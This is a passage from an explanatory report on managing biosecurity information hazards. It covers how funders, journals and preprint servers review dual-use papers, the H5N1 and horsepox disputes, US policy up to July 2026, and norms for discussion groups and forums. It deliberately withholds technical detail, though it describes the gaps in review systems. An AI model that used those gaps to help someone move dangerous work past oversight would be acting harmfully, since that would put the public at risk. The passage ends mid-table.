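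Some experts favour more publicity. One argued for publicising the risks of horsepox synthesis because policymakers were paying too little attention and had solutions available. This expert said that weaknesses that need new laws or money "usually don't fix themselves", but wants warnings to be measured and to point towards solutions. The expert also sees a large difference between speaking to policymakers or scientists and immediately writing a newspaper opinion piece. An alarmist tone can provoke an overreaction. The expert who asks about purpose warns that it can also damage the speaker's credibility, because many listeners already find such scenarios outlandish.

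Scientists cannot control what a journalist prints, so they should decide before the interview which details to leave out. They should also make clear which claims other laboratories have confirmed. In the botulinum case, the first news reports stated as fact that no available treatment worked, although only one team had tested the toxin. More than a year passed before reporters could tell the public that a treatment worked.

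### Whether warnings inspire attackers

The experts disagree about whether public warnings encourage the attacks they are meant to prevent. One worries about attention hazards and speaks publicly only when there is no other way to reach the intended audience. This expert also does not think biosecurity should become a popular movement.

Another expert thinks exciting stories are the real problem, because someone who hears that a person in a garage could kill a billion people in two months may find the idea attractive. According to this expert, the work would actually take far longer, cost a great deal, meet many obstacles and probably end in arrest. The expert thinks describing it honestly makes biology look like a bad choice for a lone attacker.

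Al-Zawahiri's message gives each side some support, because the warnings that caught his attention had stressed how easy the weapons were to make. More realistic warnings might have interested him less or made no difference, and a well-funded group or a state may not mind a project that takes years. No experiment has compared how the two kinds of warning affect people who want to cause harm, and it is hard to see how anyone could run one.

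Most public warnings are still better when they are realistic about how difficult an attack would be, because exaggerating how easy it is misleads officials and tempts attackers. WKNO's report on toxin H did this reasonably well. It described how poisonous botulinum toxin is, but also mentioned that spreading it would be difficult and that Aum Shinrikyo's attempts had failed.

A speaker who stresses how difficult biological misuse is should avoid explaining the difficulties in technical detail. Saying that past programmes failed despite money and trained staff may discourage someone from trying, but a precise account of what went wrong and how to avoid it could help them succeed. The claim must also still be true. If AI makes some of the work easier, a description of the obstacles that was accurate in 2020 may no longer deter anyone who checks it, and officials who rely on it may prepare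 too little.

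## Reviewing a scientific paper before publication

After a scientist decides what to put in a paper, any of the people who fund, host or publish the work can still object. They have different powers, and very few have used them.

### Who can stop a paper

Suppose a team at an American university wants to study why the Velm vaccine fails in some cattle, and the work might produce a vaccine-resistant strain. People could intervene at several stages.

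| Stage | Who decides | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Funder | Refuse the grant or attach conditions | Nobody knows the results yet |
| Laboratory work | University review committee | Demand changes or halt the work | It relies on what the researchers report |
| Preprint | Staff of the preprint server | Decline to post the manuscript | They check quickly, and authors can post it elsewhere |
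| Submission | Journal editor | Seek specialist review, ask for cuts or reject the paper | Authors can try another journal |
| Any stage | Government | Advise, classify the work or require an export licence | Officials can hardly classify work that a team has already done in the open |

The funder and the university have the most control, because they can stop a project before it produces a dangerous result. Under the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, the independent panel that reviews borderline projects should normally answer within 90 days. The team's plan for reducing the risks can include a promise to alert journals before submitting a manuscript. Authors must tell the editor about their precautions, any limits the funder placed on information, and the status of the university's review, but only if the journal asks them to identify such work in their cover letters.

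### What journals and preprint servers check

Springer, one of the largest scientific publishers, applies a common test in its policy *Dual Use Research of Concern*. Editors decline a paper if the risk of misuse is greater than the benefit of publishing it, and they may consult experts or ask reviewers to assess only that risk. Springer may also retract or remove a paper after publication, but readers who saved copies will still have them.

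An editor must first notice that a paper needs extra review. *Science Editor*, a magazine for journal editors, describes two methods. The American Society for Microbiology gives referees a checkbox on their forms to alert the editor. *Science* and *PNAS* ask authors to flag their own work if it is potentially dangerous, and tell them that security experts may comment on it. Either method can fail, because a referee who knows cattle vaccines well may never have thought about weapons, and an author who wants a quick decision has a reason not to volunteer for extra review.

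Many journals have had no method for reviewing dual-use papers. David Resnik and colleagues at a US government health institute surveyed 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, only 7.7% of the 155 had a written policy on dual-use papers, and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use". The survey is more than a decade old, but *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) also found that only a minority of journals had written policies.

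Preprint servers post manuscripts before peer review. bioRxiv, the main server for biology, screens submissions for material that might pose a health or biosecurity risk. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, argue that this screening favours speed over depth, and that neither bioRxiv nor the journals have meaningfully updated their dual-use policies since the rise of generative AI. Musunuri and colleagues conclude that scientists who post preprints must take more responsibility for consulting experts beforehand, because preprints remove a late safeguard.

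Authors can also submit a rejected paper to other journals until one accepts it. If each journal independently has a 90% chance of refusing a dangerous paper, an author who tries ten has about a 65% chance of getting it accepted. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with editors in place of scientists. Shared standards would help, but publishers do not have them. At a September 2025 meeting described in WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, publishers and editors discussed their differing definitions of dual-use research and the weakness that alternative publication routes create. The meeting ended with a call for more consistent assessment methods.

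### How rarely anyone objects

The sociologist Rappert collected figures from publishers and funders in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014). Of 16,000 sampled manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, three received an additional security review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two grant applications between 2009 and early 2014, and turned down both because of their scientific quality rather than dual-use concerns.

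Musunuri and colleagues mention a journal that rejected papers on smallpox and anthrax for security reasons. But editors who receive gain-of-function papers have almost always published them in full, according to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*. They usually ask the authors for more detail about safety and security, and often add an editorial about the work's scientific value.

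The low numbers could mean that dangerous papers are rare, as the American government's biosecurity advisory board expected in 2007, or that reviewers miss them. Rappert finds the numbers remarkable because the United States had spent billions of dollars on biodefence after 2001, much of it on the kind of work most likely to raise concern. Throughout this period, scientific academies also complained that researchers, who were the ones filling in the forms, did not recognise how others could misuse their work.

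Sharma and colleagues used AI to look for papers that human reviewers might overlook. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 for terms from official control lists and found 2,361 matches. An AI model then scored the 1,000 most recent matches on 17 criteria, and 232 scored three or higher out of five on at least one criterion.

That 23% is a share of only the papers that had already matched a list of worrying terms. If the remaining matches were similar, the method would flag about 550 papers, or 1% of all the preprints. This is still at least 25 times the rate at which the two publishers flagged submissions. However, the researchers did not have experts check the results on a large scale, and on all 17 criteria, the model's answers varied too much across repeated runs to meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions. An abstract may also mention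 a worrying subject without helping anyone to do harm. The 1% is therefore a rough estimate of how many papers deserve a second look, and the number that deserve any restriction is probably far smaller.

### Mousepox

The 2001 mousepox paper helped make publication a security question. The Australian researchers had set out to develop a contraceptive for mice but produced a dangerous virus instead, and they had to choose between publishing and staying silent. Lewis and colleagues report stories of other scientists who had faced a similar surprise and quietly destroyed their virus stocks. The Australian government preferred to publish the work to warn other laboratories.

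Some experts thought the paper helped defenders because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox and prompted work on drugs. This benefit depended more on the general finding than on the method. The researchers could perhaps have published the warning and withheld the details of the method, but journals had no agreed procedure for doing so at the time.

The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed made bioterrorism a political priority in the United States. Rappert writes that the new laws mostly tightened control of the microbes themselves, but some advisers wanted to go further. George Poste, who led a Defense Department task force on bioterrorism, called on biology to "lose its innocence" and on biologists to accept some vetting of research and publications. Poste and others also warned scientists that if they did not discuss controls themselves,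 politicians might impose harsher ones.

### The two influenza papers

The largest dispute began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in an animal model. H5N1 rarely spreads between people, but it had killed about half of those with confirmed infections. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method and submitted his to *Nature*. Both papers went to the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

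Accounts of the board's first recommendation differ. Lewis and colleagues write that the board recommended against publishing the papers. But *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, which cites the board's own statements, says the board wanted certain details redacted and made available only to people with a certifiable need to know. Rappert likewise says the board wanted the papers published without those details. The confusion is understandable, because the board did oppose full publication and recommended redaction with managed access instead.

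The plan failed because nobody could run the managed access. One laboratory was in the Netherlands and the journals had readers around the world, so no authority was both able and willing to decide who should receive the details. Many surveillance laboratories in countries with bird flu outbreaks would have had a strong claim to them. Under the 1985 directive, American officials could not impose redaction, and classification was impractical because scientists had done the work in ordinary laboratories and had already discussed it.

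Meanwhile, about 40 influenza researchers announced a pause in this kind of work. In February 2012, participants at a WHO meeting heard unpublished information about the experiments and concluded that the journals should publish both papers in full, but only after more effort to explain them to the public. On 29 March, the American government announced a policy requiring agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, Akst reported the next day in *Risky Research Review*.

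The board met again that week to consider revised versions of both papers. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The reversal did not settle whether the benefits outweighed the risks. After months of study, and with more information than any editor would normally have, a third of the members who voted on Fouchier's paper still opposed publishing it. The choice between full publication and redaction had also changed since the board's first recommendation. Managed access had proved unworkable, so redaction would have kept the details from the laboratories that watch for dangerous strains as well as from attackers.

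The Dutch government also told Fouchier that sending the revised manuscript to an American journal counted as exporting sensitive technology and required a licence. Fouchier applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. His institution, Erasmus Medical Center, then challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

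Export control gives a government real power over a manuscript, which the American board never had. But the rules exempt basic scientific research, and scientists and officials can easily disagree about which work is basic. A licence also controls only what crosses a border, so it would not have prevented Fouchier from describing the results to a Dutch audience.

### Horsepox

The horsepox paper was published with less official involvement. A team at the University of Alberta in Canada had re-created the virus with money from an American drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine. The scientists described the work to a WHO committee in 2016, and newspapers reported it in 2017. Two journals rejected the paper. A third, *PLOS ONE*, referred it to a committee on dual-use research. The committee judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and the journal published the paper in January 2018.

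By then, refusing to publish would have achieved less than it might have two years earlier. Everyone who followed the subject knew the team had succeeded, so the journal could withhold only the details. It could still have asked for cuts. The committee also had to judge benefits that depended partly on a company's plans for a product, which virologists are not especially qualified to assess.

American rules would probably not have applied to a similar project in the United States. The policy then in force covered only 15 listed agents, which included smallpox but not horsepox.

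### American rules from 2003 to 2026

Most of these rules followed a scare, and they moved gradually from the journal towards the funder.

| Date | Measure | Whom it addressed | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Statement by 32 mostly American journal editors | Journals, voluntarily | Change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighs their benefits |
| 2004 | Fink report by the National Academies | Government and scientists, as advice | Review seven kinds of experiment before they begin |
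| 2012 and 2014 | Policies on dual-use research of concern | Federal agencies, then institutions | Review work on 15 listed agents |
| May 2024 | A single policy for dual-use research and enhanced pathogens | Federally funded research | Combine and widen the earlier reviews |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Federal agencies | Suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and replace the 2024 policy |
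| July 2026 | Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research | Agencies, institutions and researchers | Stop funding the most dangerous work and review borderline projects |

The Fink report, named after the geneticist who chaired the committee, already recommended reviewing projects before they began. It proposed that existing biosafety committees do the reviews, and it listed seven categories of experiments to review, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. The government created its advisory board in 2004 in response to the report. The board proposed a review system in 2007, but Rappert writes that the board then waited years for an official response, until the influenza dispute made the subject urgent.

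The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, but that same month the executive order required officials to replace it. The replacement took another 14 months. Universities that had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy then had to prepare for new rules.

The July 2026 policy is now in force and replaces those of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, but it is being implemented in stages. It gave agencies until 18 October to establish the independent panel and until 17 November to issue guidance. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until both the panel and the guidance were in place.

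The policy is enforced through funding and gives officials no general power to stop a paper. A researcher who knowingly gives a false assurance, or an institution that fails to report dangerous work, can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the assurances in which researchers state that their work raises no concern. These audits could help answer the question that Rappert's figures leave open, because they would show how often researchers miss a danger in their own projects.

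### Canada, Britain and WHO

Musunuri and colleagues explain that Canada requires every institution working with pathogens and toxins to assess the dual-use risks of its research, whoever funds it. This avoids the largest gap in the American system. But the horsepox team worked in Canada, so broad coverage does not guarantee that an assessor will recognise the danger and be willing to say no.

Britain relies heavily on its research funders, several of which have checked grant applications for possible misuse since 2005. The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, the main public funder, covers accidental release as well as deliberate misuse. This broad definition avoids arguments about which kind of danger a project poses, though specialists in laboratory accidents may know little about the risks of publication. It also fits the direction of the debate. In *A New Synthesis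 for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015), the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall observed that the argument had largely shifted from deliberate misuse to accidents. They also thought the "dual use" label had failed to identify clearly which research needed extra scrutiny.

Most countries have much less oversight. Sharma and colleagues report that fewer than 25 have formal frameworks for dual-use research of concern. WHO published a global framework in 2022 to help the others, but no country has to adopt it. In the preparatory report, *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022), WHO asked governments to introduce and enforce laws or other controls, funders and institutions to promote safety at every stage of research, and publishers to promote it in publishing.

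An invented scenario in the report shows why WHO did not want to rely on publishers alone. A visiting scientist develops a new way to modify influenza in a colleague's laboratory and submits a paper to a leading journal. The managing editor cannot tell whether anyone could misuse the method. WHO asks who should review the manuscript for security threats, and whether the two laboratories should have trained or vetted the visitor. Several people have already missed a chance to raise the problem before the editor has to decide.

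### Why the journal stage is late

In both the influenza and horsepox cases, scientists had presented their results before a journal decided what to print. Co-authors, students, referees and conference audiences may know the main finding by then, so editors can usually withhold only the method.

Lewis and colleagues also warn that public argument over whether a paper should appear reveals to malicious actors which approaches experts consider most dangerous. The influenza dispute ran for about nine months and drew far more attention to the two papers than ordinary publication would have. An editor with serious doubts should therefore consult early and privately, while the journal and authors can still agree on cuts and no one outside has taken a side.

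Late review is also unfair to authors. A team that has spent three years on an approved project will reasonably object to hearing that its results are too dangerous to publish, and its students may need the paper to get jobs. If the project had been refused at the proposal stage, the team would have lost only a few weeks of writing.

Privately funded work may reach a journal without any official review. The July 2026 policy partly addresses this by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science funding to look for dangerous work that others are paying for and report it once a year. It only encourages institutions without such funding to follow similar procedures, although ignoring them may hurt their chances of receiving federal money later. According to the policy, stopping all such work would require new legislation.

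The gap matters because companies do some of this research. In a 2024 survey of people working at American institutions, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* found that 9 of 49 respondents at private for-profit organisations said their workplace conducted dual-use research of concern, as did 89 of 209 at public institutions. Respondents used their own understanding of the term, and many of the companies may also receive federal grants, so the survey cannot measure how much research falls outside the rules.

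Earlier review would have worked better for two of the three projects than for the third. The influenza and horsepox projects were designed to produce the results that caused concern, so a funder could have debated both before they began. The mousepox project was proposed as research on mouse contraception, and although a rival group later called its result predictable, a reviewer would have needed unusual foresight to see the danger in the proposal. Journals must therefore keep checking papers even if funders become much better at checking proposals.

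### What early review costs ordinary research

The main objection to early review is that it burdens many harmless projects to catch a few dangerous ones. Suppose a funder receives 10,000 proposals, of which four are dangerous. A screening test catches all four but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The funder must then examine about 204 projects in depth, 200 of them harmless. If each examination takes 90 days, those 200 teams lose a total of about 49 years.

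A vague definition makes this worse. If cautious universities flagged 10% of harmless projects instead of 2%, about 1,000 teams would have to wait. Critics of the July 2026 policy fear a similar result. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation worry that the wording will complicate the rules. Institutions also face large penalties for missing a dangerous project and none for delaying a safe one, so they have good reason to flag too many.

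The American Society for Microbiology objects to the bans as well as the delays. In a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, it says the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and shutting them down would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would prefer investment in safer facilities and training. Better facilities reduce accidents but not the risk that someone misuses a published result.

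These drawbacks are a reason to design early review carefully, but they do not make late review a good substitute. A short first screen can clear most proposals within minutes, as RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative intend theirs to do, leaving only a few for longer examination. Speed matters at the second stage too. Atanda and colleagues blame slow and opaque procedures for the small number of projects that went through earlier American reviews. The July 2026 policy allows a faster review, within 30 days, for work that a declared health emergency or national security requires, provided the work's potential benefits exceed its risks.

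Funders could also remove checks that achieve little. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed to comments on 19 October, proposes extending the agency's biosafety rules from genetic engineering to all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research. The proposal covers laboratory safety, not publication, but the same scientists and committees would have to carry out both kinds of review. They could use the time saved on harmless experiments to review the few that might produce a dangerous paper.

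## Running a discussion group or specialist forum

Someone who leads a course, reading group, hobbyist laboratory or online forum needs to settle most questions about what can be shared before the discussion starts. A journal editor can take weeks to decide whether to publish a method, but an organiser may have only a few seconds before a speaker finishes the sentence.

Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guidance for this situation. The May 2024 version is for people who lead or take part in an introductory pandemics course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. They call it a work in progress and expect some experienced colleagues to disagree with parts of it.

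### Six recommendations

Above all, they advise groups not to brainstorm new ways to cause harm with biology, even as a red-teaming exercise. A single session is unlikely to do much damage, but the risk adds up across many groups. If each session had a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a dangerous new idea, 500 sessions would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one. Participants would gain little, since newcomers can seldom build a defence against the threats they think of.

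Some organisers want to try it with a few trusted people. Bakerlee and Alexanian generally discourage this too, because it is hard to tell who is trustworthy. Their examples include Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for the Soviet Union, and American soldiers who exposed nuclear weapons secrets through flashcard apps. All had passed official checks that no reading group could match. Bakerlee and Alexanian are more favourable to teams that test AI models for misuse, because the results can lead directly to better safeguards and the published tests have concentrated on known methods.

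The second recommendation is to discuss threats from well-known history, such as smallpox, the 1918 influenza pandemic or the Soviet weapons programme. If members want something worse, they can invent a virus and specify only its effects. The guidance suggests "SARS-CoV-X", which might kill 99% of the people it infects, spread as easily as measles, resist every current vaccine, or pass between people for six months before anyone feels ill. The group can then discuss how long hospitals would keep working or who would deliver food, but it should not speculate about the biology that could produce such a virus.

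A group cannot learn which threats are likely by discussing an invented virus, and this might matter to someone choosing between a career in vaccines and one in air filtration. Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that they worked out their own priorities mostly from past weapons programmes and gain-of-function research, and they would bet that such choices rarely depend on how a speculative threat works. They are only two people, but their claim is plausible for newcomers, who are usually choosing between broad fields.

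Third, they recommend focusing on measures that work against many threats, such as strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention and building systems that sequence all the genetic material in a sample to detect unfamiliar microbes as well as familiar ones. People can work on these measures without describing a particular attack, and many questions remain about how to do them well. Some caution is still needed because a few vaccine technologies could help an attacker.

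The other three recommendations concern how people treat one another. Members should consult someone experienced before they publish a blog post or launch a hackathon, because one person's misjudgement can release information that everyone else has kept quiet. They should step in kindly when a conversation goes wrong, because everyone will make mistakes. They should also ask for help, which the course staff and both writers offer, so that beginners do not have to make hard decisions alone.

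### Where the safe-topic list draws the line

Some newcomers will avoid the subject altogether if an organiser tells them only to be careful. Bakerlee and Alexanian therefore list topics they would not worry about people discussing, and they checked the list with experienced colleagues. It includes the horsepox and mousepox papers, one of the two bird flu papers, official lists of controlled pathogens, and the fact that accidental releases from laboratories are fairly common.

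Everything on the list is well known, which is a stricter test than being public, because drawing attention to an obscure public fact can still be dangerous. Four of the entries also come with a limit.

| Generally safe to discuss | Information hazard |
|---|---|
| An invented virus with terrible effects | The biology that could produce those effects |
| Some DNA suppliers screen their orders poorly | A list of those suppliers |
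| In theory, someone could make a weapon that targets particular people | Specific mechanisms that could do this |
| How much AI models reveal about familiar biological weapons | Their ability to come up with new ones |

A group debating whether governments should require DNA suppliers to screen orders needs to know that some suppliers screen badly. Naming those suppliers would add little to the debate, but would tell a malicious buyer where to order. Anyone who compiles a list of them can send it privately to regulators and the suppliers themselves.

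An organiser can apply the same reasoning to other topics by asking whether a detail would change the group's conclusion. Participants in a seminar on the fictional Velm virus may need to know that border checks miss some infected cattle, but not which crossing misses the most. The entry on AI needs the most frequent review because its linked studies tested models that are now long out of date.

Fiction is a harder case. A reader of the essay by Crawford and colleagues commented that near-future novels often describe attacks clearly, and might inspire a poorly educated attacker more than a technical discussion would. A book club can hardly ignore the plot, but it can discuss whether the characters responded sensibly without working out whether the attack would succeed.

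### Four ways to step in

Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest interrupting, reframing, or redirecting a conversation that is becoming dangerous, or acting later.

One evening Tom remarks that the farm inspections in the reading look easy to fool, and two other members start suggesting how. Amara interrupts: "Can I stop us? We've gone from whether inspections work to how to beat them." Tom agrees, and they return to the reading. Interrupting is easiest if the group agreed at its first meeting that anyone may do it, because then nobody hears it as an accusation.

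When someone interrupts, the group should do a quick check rather than ban the topic. A minute's pause does little harm, but if every interruption ended the topic, the most cautious member could veto the whole discussion.

The following week, the seminar debates whether a country should stockpile the Velm vaccine. Lena asks how the virus might change to escape it. Amara reframes the question: "Let's say the vaccine stops working on the first day. Is the stockpile still worth the money?" Lena had a good reason for asking, and the group can now weigh the risk of wasting the money without discussing how the virus might escape the vaccine.

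Later Amara hosts a public online lecture with 80 people listening. A veterinarian mentions in passing exactly which infected animals the border test misses. Nobody reacts. Amara says, "Thank you. We haven't talked yet about who pays farmers for the cattle they lose," and calls on the next person. Afterwards she cuts the remark from the recording and phones the veterinarian to explain why.

Amara redirects the discussion here because most of the audience had probably not noticed the remark, and an open objection would have shown them that it was true and important. Objecting openly is most dangerous when a detail is specific and correct, few people have noticed it, and the audience is large or includes strangers. On a written forum, a public reply asking the author to delete a sentence may draw more readers to it. Once several people are asking follow-up questions, however, changing the subject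 will probably fail, and the organiser may as well openly ask them to stop.

The last option is to raise the concern privately after the event. Suppose a guest speaker hints at what sounds like an unpublished result. Amara lets it pass and calls the next day: "One part of your talk made me uneasy, and I'd rather not put it in an email." The speaker says the result is already published and widely known, and Amara drops the matter. If she had objected during the talk, she would have embarrassed a guest and drawn attention to a harmless remark. Sometimes it is better to do nothing at all, and Bakerlee and Alexanian advise people to pick their battles.

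These methods suit conversations that drift by accident, but they are less useful when two members have thought about a topic and still disagree about whether it is dangerous. Bakerlee and Alexanian say they have no great general advice for this beyond patience and their list of safe topics. A workable rule is to set the disputed detail aside for the day and let both members put the question to an experienced outsider.

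### What other communities have written down

The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* sets rules for a public website about effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies* (March 2020) covers LessWrong, a related forum about reasoning and AI. In it, an administrator explains how they would handle a dangerous post, but this is a personal account and not a complete code. iGEM's *Can too much knowledge be a bad thing?* (2022) describes how the student competition deals with hazards in its teams' projects. Amateur biologists drafted two codes of ethics at congresses in 2011, one for Europe and one for North America. DIYbio (2011) published the North American code for the hobbyist movement.

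| Community | What it restricts | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Forum | "Information hazards that concern us" | Moderators | They may delete the post or edit out part of it |
| LessWrong | Designs for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses that adversaries could attack now | Administrators | They return the post to the author's drafts, talk to the author, and remove it if the author does not care about the harm |
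| iGEM | New kinds of misuse, and weaknesses that nobody can readily fix | Competition staff, with a safety committee | They discourage the team from discussing the finding and privately tell those who need to know |
| DIYbio | Uses that are not peaceful; no limit on sharing information | Each group for itself | The codes contain no procedure |

The EA Forum gives its moderators the most discretion, because the guide does not define which hazards concern them, so authors cannot easily tell in advance what will be removed. The moderators compensate by moderating fairly lightly, telling authors when they remove something, and discussing whether a revised version would be acceptable. Anyone can appeal a decision, even anonymously, though the forum was still working on a process to have someone outside the moderation team review every appeal.

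LessWrong's administrator would restrict much less, and described the two categories clearly enough for most authors to recognise them. Returning a post to the author's drafts is also a good first step, because it takes the text off the public site while the administrator and author talk, and lets the author correct the problem and publish again. The administrator would also put the author in touch with others who have thought about such risks. The administrator acknowledged that nobody can stop the author from posting elsewhere, but did not want LessWrong, which ranks highly in search engines, to make the material easy to find.

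iGEM can act earlier than either forum because it learns about projects while students are still working on them. Its *Safety Rules* (2021) require every team to submit a form describing the project's risks and the steps taken to manage them. Members of the competition's safety committee review these forms, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada (2026), whose Centre for Biosecurity has long belonged to the committee. At the final event, they also deal with problems that judges flag and can discipline teams.

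The staff encourage teams to talk freely about risks that are well known or that existing countermeasures can handle, partly so that other students see biosecurity as a normal part of the work. If a finding could help one group of defenders but might do harm more widely, the staff help the team adapt its message. They discourage discussion only in the most serious cases, which they say arise occasionally.

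iGEM might seem to contradict the advice against brainstorming, because it asks students to think about how someone could misuse their work. But each team examines a project it is already doing, and staff are ready to receive the answer. A reading group that invents threats as an exercise has no such project to make safer, and usually nobody to tell.

The hobbyist codes lean furthest towards openness. Both emphasise transparency and open access, but neither explains what to do if sharing a result would conflict with using biotechnology peacefully. The European draft comes closer, because the version on the DIYbio site also asks members to recognise the limits of their knowledge, listen carefully to concerns and remain accountable for their actions. DIYbio's *Code of Ethics* notes that nobody has formally revised either code since 2011.

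Light rules are reasonable for most hobbyist laboratories. The Royal Society of Biology says the link between biohackers' actual projects and the skill to make bioweapons is "frequently overstated", and points to the movement's culture of responsibility. But amateurs can now buy tools and advice that few had in 2011. DIYbio invites groups to adapt its code, so a laboratory could add a sentence naming someone for members to consult before sharing a result that might help someone cause serious harm.

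### Reporting a problem privately

Reporting a dangerous post to a moderator can spread the information the report is meant to restrict. If someone emails the moderator the dangerous paragraph and explains why it would work, the email is a second copy, and the explanation makes it more useful to anyone planning misuse. The moderator may forward the email to colleagues for advice, and every copy may stay in a searchable inbox for years.

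Bakerlee and Alexanian therefore ask people to leave sensitive details out of their contact form and emails. The first message should say only that there is a concern, and the two can then arrange a safer way to talk, such as a phone call. The person reporting the concern can remain anonymous.

Readers of the EA Forum can report a post or comment by selecting "Report" in the menu beside it and writing a note, which goes directly to the moderators. The report identifies the post or comment, so the note does not need to quote it. The moderators welcome reports from people who are unsure whether a post breaks a rule. Appeals have a wider audience that includes the moderation team, the forum's team and some staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, so an author who wants to defend a deleted passage should not paste it into the appeal form.

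A good first message to the organiser of the Velm seminar might read, "I'm worried about the third comment in yesterday's discussion of border checks. Could you hide it until we've spoken? I can explain by phone this afternoon." The organiser then knows where the problem is and how urgent it seems, without a written explanation of the danger. The organiser can then bring in a biologist if necessary, preferably one who agreed in advance to help.

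iGEM gives a safety address for questions about information hazards, and its staff pass serious findings on so that governments can include them in threat assessments. Hobbyists once had a similar source of advice. DIYbio helped launch a service called Ask a Biosafety Expert in January 2013, but it ran for only several years. An amateur laboratory without such a service could ask a biosafety officer at a nearby university to take its calls.

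### When "infohazard" ends the conversation

Rules like these can also stop ordinary conversations. Crawford and colleagues complain that someone can end a discussion just by calling out "Info hazard!" and may then refuse to give reasons because those might be hazardous too. In the comments on their essay, Spiracular describes several in-person discussions of disease that others cut short or turned into long debates about information hazards. Spiracular thought some of the concerns were genuine, but that many people had a better grasp of the slogan than of the biology involved.

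Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a LessWrong user asked whether the site should delete a post criticising the CDC, on the grounds that it was an information hazard. The concern was that readers who stopped trusting the agency might later ignore a quarantine and die. The LessWrong administrator refused, arguing that people needed to know how far they could rely on official advice, and that institutions are most likely to improve when their failures are public during a crisis.

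A critic of the post then replied that the actual objection had been that it contained factual errors and encouraged people who knew nothing about the disease to ignore the CDC. Those are good reasons to correct a post or ask for a better one, and the author could have answered them, but the talk of information hazards turned a dispute about accuracy into one about censorship.

The administrator, who had spent hundreds of hours thinking about information hazards, also used the term loosely. *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong's Infohazard Policies* counts an argument with a false conclusion as an information hazard, although Bostrom's definition covers only true information. With such a broad meaning, almost any mistaken or unwelcome post qualifies, so the term no longer helps a moderator decide what to remove.

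Gregory Lewis, replying to Crawford and colleagues, writes that information hazards are often not the main reason for discretion in biosecurity. The field involves governments and other powerful interests, and inexperienced people can easily offend those whose support they need. This may be a fair reason to ask a newcomer not to publish an open letter, but the organiser should then give that reason, because a newcomer who hears only "infohazard" cannot tell whether the letter is dangerous or merely tactless.

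People who cannot learn where the limits are may leave. Crawford and colleagues imagine a talented biology graduate who looks at a community's discussions, finds nothing about the most serious risks, and concludes that nobody there takes them seriously. Bakerlee and Alexanian concede that caution makes it harder for new people to understand the field, and they agree with an objection included in their own guidance, that all this is awful for clear thinking. Their list of safe topics is a partial remedy. An organiser can hand it out at the first meeting, along with the name of someone who will answer questions in private.

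Silence can also remove an informal safety check. Crawford and colleagues recall that in the early 1970s a graduate student told other students that her laboratory was considering an experiment to combine DNA from a virus and from bacteria. A scientist named Pollack heard about it and warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, of a danger the laboratory had not fully considered. If the student had believed that she should never discuss risky work, Pollack might not have heard about it in time. A rule against inventing attacks should therefore leave members free to ask a colleague whether their own experiment is safe.

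Frustrated members may also start their own group. Crawford and colleagues give an invented example in which people who find a forum's rules too strict set up another with hardly any. They offer no real case from biology, so nobody knows how often this happens. A breakaway group would probably attract the members who are least patient with caution and leave them without an experienced moderator who could speak to them privately. An organiser who restricts only a few kinds of detail, and explains the reasons in general terms, gives members less reason to leave.

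## Moderating a large public platform

A company with a billion users cannot phone a member about a careless remark the way the organiser of a small forum can. Its moderators judge posts by strangers, under rules the company wrote mainly for guns and bombs. These rules generally let people discuss weapons but not explain how to make or use them.

### What the rules forbid

Facebook and Instagram apply Meta's *Violence and incitement* policy. YouTube's *Harmful or dangerous content policy* covers videos, comments and links to other sites. California required social media companies to describe their rules. TikTok did so in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), and the discussion site Reddit did so in a similar report for early 2024. Discord, a chat service made up of separate communities, explains its policy in its *Dangerous and Regulated Goods Policy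 Explainer*.

| Service | What it forbids | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
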